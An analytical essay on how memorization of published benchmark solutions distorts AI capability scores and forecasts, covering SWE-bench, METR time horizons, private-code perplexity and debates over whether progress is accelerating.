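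Ruis and colleagues found that models answering questions about slopes drew on documents that explained the method, and described this as unlike retrieval. Their finding is some of the most direct evidence against this view. A supporter of Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieved the method and filled in the numbers. But that definition of retrieval also covers most of what human programmers do, and it no longer predicts that models will fail on unfamiliar problems.

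The renaming result has also weakened with newer models. Later in 2024, Kambhampati's own group found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved nearly all of the ordinary puzzles and about half of the renamed ones. Models have since solved new contest problems and proved theorems that nobody had proved before. It is difficult to explain these results as recall of anything more than the parts of each solution.

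Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, starts from almost the same description of training but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes a language model as a compressor of a very large body of data and regards this compression as the main source of its intelligence. Whether the patterns a compressor finds amount to understanding is partly a question of definition, but researchers can measure how well those patterns work on unseen material.

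Kambhampati's practical advice has held up better than his account of what models can do. Many of the strongest recent results come from systems that propose many answers and check them with tests, a compiler or Lean.

### Errors of level and errors of trend

Whether recall's inflation of scores is changing matters more to a forecaster than whether scores are too high. The table shows four hypothetical models, each of which generalizes 10 points better than the last.

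| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without recall (g) | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Score if c stays at 20% | 52% | 60% | 68% | 76% |
| Score if c grows from 0% to 30% in equal steps | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |

When c stays at 20%, every score is too high, but scores still rise by 8 points per model, close to the true 10, so the error is mainly in the level of the scores. When c grows, the first score is right, but scores rise by an average of 13 points per model, so a forecaster who extended this trend would expect progress to be almost a third faster than it is.

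Exposure is likely to grow because a benchmark's questions spread across the web after publication, later models have later training cutoffs, and larger models memorize more from the same number of copies. But it can shrink if developers filter their data better or train for longer on new text. If exposure stops growing, scores will rise more slowly even though the models are improving as fast as before.

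SWE-bench Verified shows how misleading a single benchmark's trend can be. *How good is Mythos?*, a 2026 analysis of public results, compared Claude Mythos Preview with the trend among earlier models. The model was ten months ahead on Verified, about three months ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, and only one or two months ahead on a broad index of capabilities. Its lead on Verified was so large partly because scores there had barely moved for nearly a year.

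The benchmark itself may have caused that plateau. OpenAI had found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks, which would limit a model's fair score to about 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit at 80.8%. A forecaster looking only at Verified would have seen progress stall and then leap, while other tests showed a much steadier rise.

Switching to Pro may not solve the problem. Anthropic's memorization auditor gave Mythos Preview's solutions a median probability of being memorized of 42% on Pro and 35% on Verified, according to the analysis's reading of Anthropic's published chart. Either this model's solutions are at least as likely to be memorized on Pro as on the older benchmark, or the auditor's probabilities are unreliable.

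### Turning scores into time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has a model attempt many tasks and fits a curve to the results. *How to game the METR plot* describes the curve as logistic, which can be written as:

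P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

In April 2026, a commenter on an online forum used curves of this kind to convert SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. The commenter assumed that every model has the same slope and that task lengths, inferred from the timestamps of code changes, follow a log-normal distribution. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% became a horizon of 6 hours, and Mythos Preview's 93.9% became 34 hours. The models appeared 61 days apart, which implies a doubling time of about 24 days. METR's recent estimate was about four months.

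Such a conversion is very sensitive to small errors because it depends on the odds of success rather than the percentage. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Anthropic's filter narrowed Mythos Preview's lead by at most 3.5 points, so a simple test is to subtract 3.5 points from the model's score.

| Score | Odds of passing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80.8% (Opus 4.6) | 4.2 to 1 | 1.44 |
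| 90.4% (Mythos Preview minus 3.5 points) | 9.4 to 1 | 2.24 |
| 93.9% (Mythos Preview) | 15.4 to 1 | 2.73 |

If 3.5 points of the score came from recall, removing them would cut the log-odds gain over Opus 4.6 from 1.30 to 0.81, or by about 38%. If the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to the log-odds, which is only roughly true here, the horizon would then be about 18 hours instead of 34. Near a score of 50%, the same 3.5 points would change the log-odds by only 0.14.

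The calculation is an illustration rather than a corrected estimate, because Anthropic's filter removed problems from both models' scores and may have missed some recall. Flawed tasks are a bigger difficulty, because they put Verified's real ceiling below 100% by an amount nobody knew. The commenter had never published the method for that reason, since without that figure the horizons "could really be anything".

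### METR's own tasks

Recall is less likely to affect METR's time horizons than those calculated from SWE-bench results. SWE-bench's fixes are public on GitHub, whereas METR had many of its longer tasks written for the suite and keeps most of those private. A model may still have trained on similar tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers actively try to improve their models at the kinds of work the suite contains.

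The main weakness now is that the suite has few long, difficult tasks. METR also more often has to guess how long such tasks would take a person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval includes both of the forum's figures, 6 and 34 hours. With so few long tasks, recalling the solution to even one or two could noticeably change the estimate.

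In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March she considered her forecast much too low, but the test had become too easy to measure how much faster the trend was moving than she had expected.

*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic criticism that, once METR has assumed a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost automatically continue the trend of steady doubling. It is right to warn that a single long task can matter a lot, but the criticism goes too far. Models still have to solve harder tasks for the horizon to grow, and nothing in the formula makes them do so on schedule.

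Uncertainty about human times mostly affects the length of the estimated horizons, not how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and for times based on only a few people. Including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

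An error that grows with task length would be the exception. If METR recruits stronger programmers for its harder tasks, those tasks will appear shorter than they should, and the doubling time will be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Increasing human time by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who expects the fast growth in the first range to continue in the second will be too optimistic,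 whether or not any model has memorized anything.

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

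### Prediction loss on private code

Another way to avoid published answers is to measure how well a model predicts code that it has never seen. Pachocki proposes this as a common measure of progress for AI developers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the measure, log-perplexity, as the model's loss averaged over the tokens of a text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

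This is the same loss that pretraining reduces. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token (e^−0.99 and so on).

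Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a two-segment line to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out one internal model. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Recall of the test files is a poor explanation for the drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76, provided that OpenAI kept those files out of the training data. A leak could lower the average loss, because a memorized passage has a loss close to zero, but a model would have to memorize about a sixth of the test data to produce a drop this large. The falling loss is therefore good evidence that newer models have learned more patterns that carry over to unseen code.

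Some of those patterns may be specific. Private code contains copied library functions and standard solutions to common problems, and semantic duplicates in public code will make these easier to predict. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the private code, later models that write code in similar ways might also predict it more easily. A model could therefore recall some of what a private file contains, even though it was never trained on the file itself.

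### What a lower loss leaves out

Loss is an average over every token, but a single wrong token can make a program fail. If a model gives each of two arbitrary numbers in a private 50-token function like `parcel_fee` a probability of 1 in 1,000, and every other token a probability of 99%, its loss is about 0.29, and the two numbers account for 97% of that. General skill would not let it guess them. Another model could have a lower loss and still write programs that fail more often, if it were better at predicting comments and worse at predicting the tokens that determine whether a program runs.

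Loss also doesn't measure most of what happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting the strength of a pretrained model, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of the progress that users saw in that period.

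In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the loss of their base models on text and code newer than all of their knowledge cutoffs. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the improvement did not depend on lower loss.

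Some of those 6.9 points could come from recall, though Ivanov's analysis doesn't test for it. The index uses ordinary benchmarks, and if their questions appeared late in a model's training, the model could gain points without predicting new text any better. This comparison can't distinguish recall from better reasoning and tool use.

The measurement also has technical problems. Models split text into tokens differently, and when a tokenizer packs more code into each token, each token is harder to predict. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's figures may not be corrected for its change of tokenizer after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the graph may be an artifact and that newer models do better partly because developers train them on more code. Ivanov adjusted for tokenizers and got much the same result with code, web pages and other text, so the focus on code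 is less worrying, at least for open models.

The code-model developer Magic also tests generalization by measuring loss on private code. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* uses Magic's own codebase and others it acquired. Magic prepared the test data with a different parser from the one it used for its training data, because a model can learn the quirks of a parser's output. Otherwise, Magic's model might have had an advantage unrelated to programming over other companies' models.

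### Is progress speeding up?

Even if the fall in OpenAI's loss is real, it may not continue at the same rate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the steep section of the graph mostly reflects catching up, and it should become less steep once the backlog is used up. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is proven.

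Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's possible explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with better pretraining might gain less from writing out a long chain of reasoning. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it has had less review than its usual research.

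Whether progress appears to have accelerated also depends on the test. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research organization Epoch AI, examined four measures and found that progress on three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. Progress on the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, did not speed up. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, the faster progress on the other three measures was still real learning, but it did not carry over to every kind of programming.

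Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a similar division on a larger scale in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their own first tests of frontier agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The METR update offers some support. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

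*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses another METR study, of research at Anthropic, to reach a very different forecast. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. It found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without needing people, less than a year away, but he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

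Recall affects this disagreement less than one might expect. It could make the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks look wider than it is, by inflating scores on public tests with fixed answers but not on new open-ended tasks. It could also make the acceleration look greater, if newer models have had more exposure to the benchmarks behind the estimate. But models also do well on new contest problems and unpublished proofs, so their strength on checkable tasks is not mainly recall. The two forecasts differ on whether skills from checkable tasks will transfer to choosing a research question or judging an argument, and correcting scores for contamination cannot settle that.

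### What to report beside a score

A score is hard to interpret without a full account of how the test was run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is a good example of such an account. It labels the benchmark as flawed and lists the prompt, the tools and the token limits. It also explains why Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits, and scores improved significantly. Comparing an old model's score from before the upgrade with a new model's score from after it would therefore overstate the progress between the models.

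Alongside the score, an evaluator should also report the model's training cutoff, the tasks' publication dates, and separate pass rates for tasks published before and after the cutoff, with the number of tasks in each group. If the model also attempted altered versions of the tasks, readers need a comparison model's results on the same versions, since the alterations may have made the tasks harder.

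Reporting a range for exposure is more honest than claiming that a test is clean. The evaluator can search the training data for solutions, including reworded ones, or, if the data is secret, look for signs of recall in the model's output. Either method will miss some cases, so the report should say how many known cases it catches. If the evidence puts c between 5% and 25%, a score of 80% corresponds to a g between 73% and 79%. Evaluators should also state how many tasks are known to have faulty tests, because a score above what a model could fairly achieve on those tests is another warning sign of recall.

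Forecasters need to estimate c, the share of benchmark problems a model solves by recall, for every model in the series, not just the latest. Suppose one model scores 70% with a c of 5%, and its successor scores 80% with a c of 25%. The score has risen by 10 points, but g, the success rate on the remaining problems, has risen by only about 5, from 68% to 73%.
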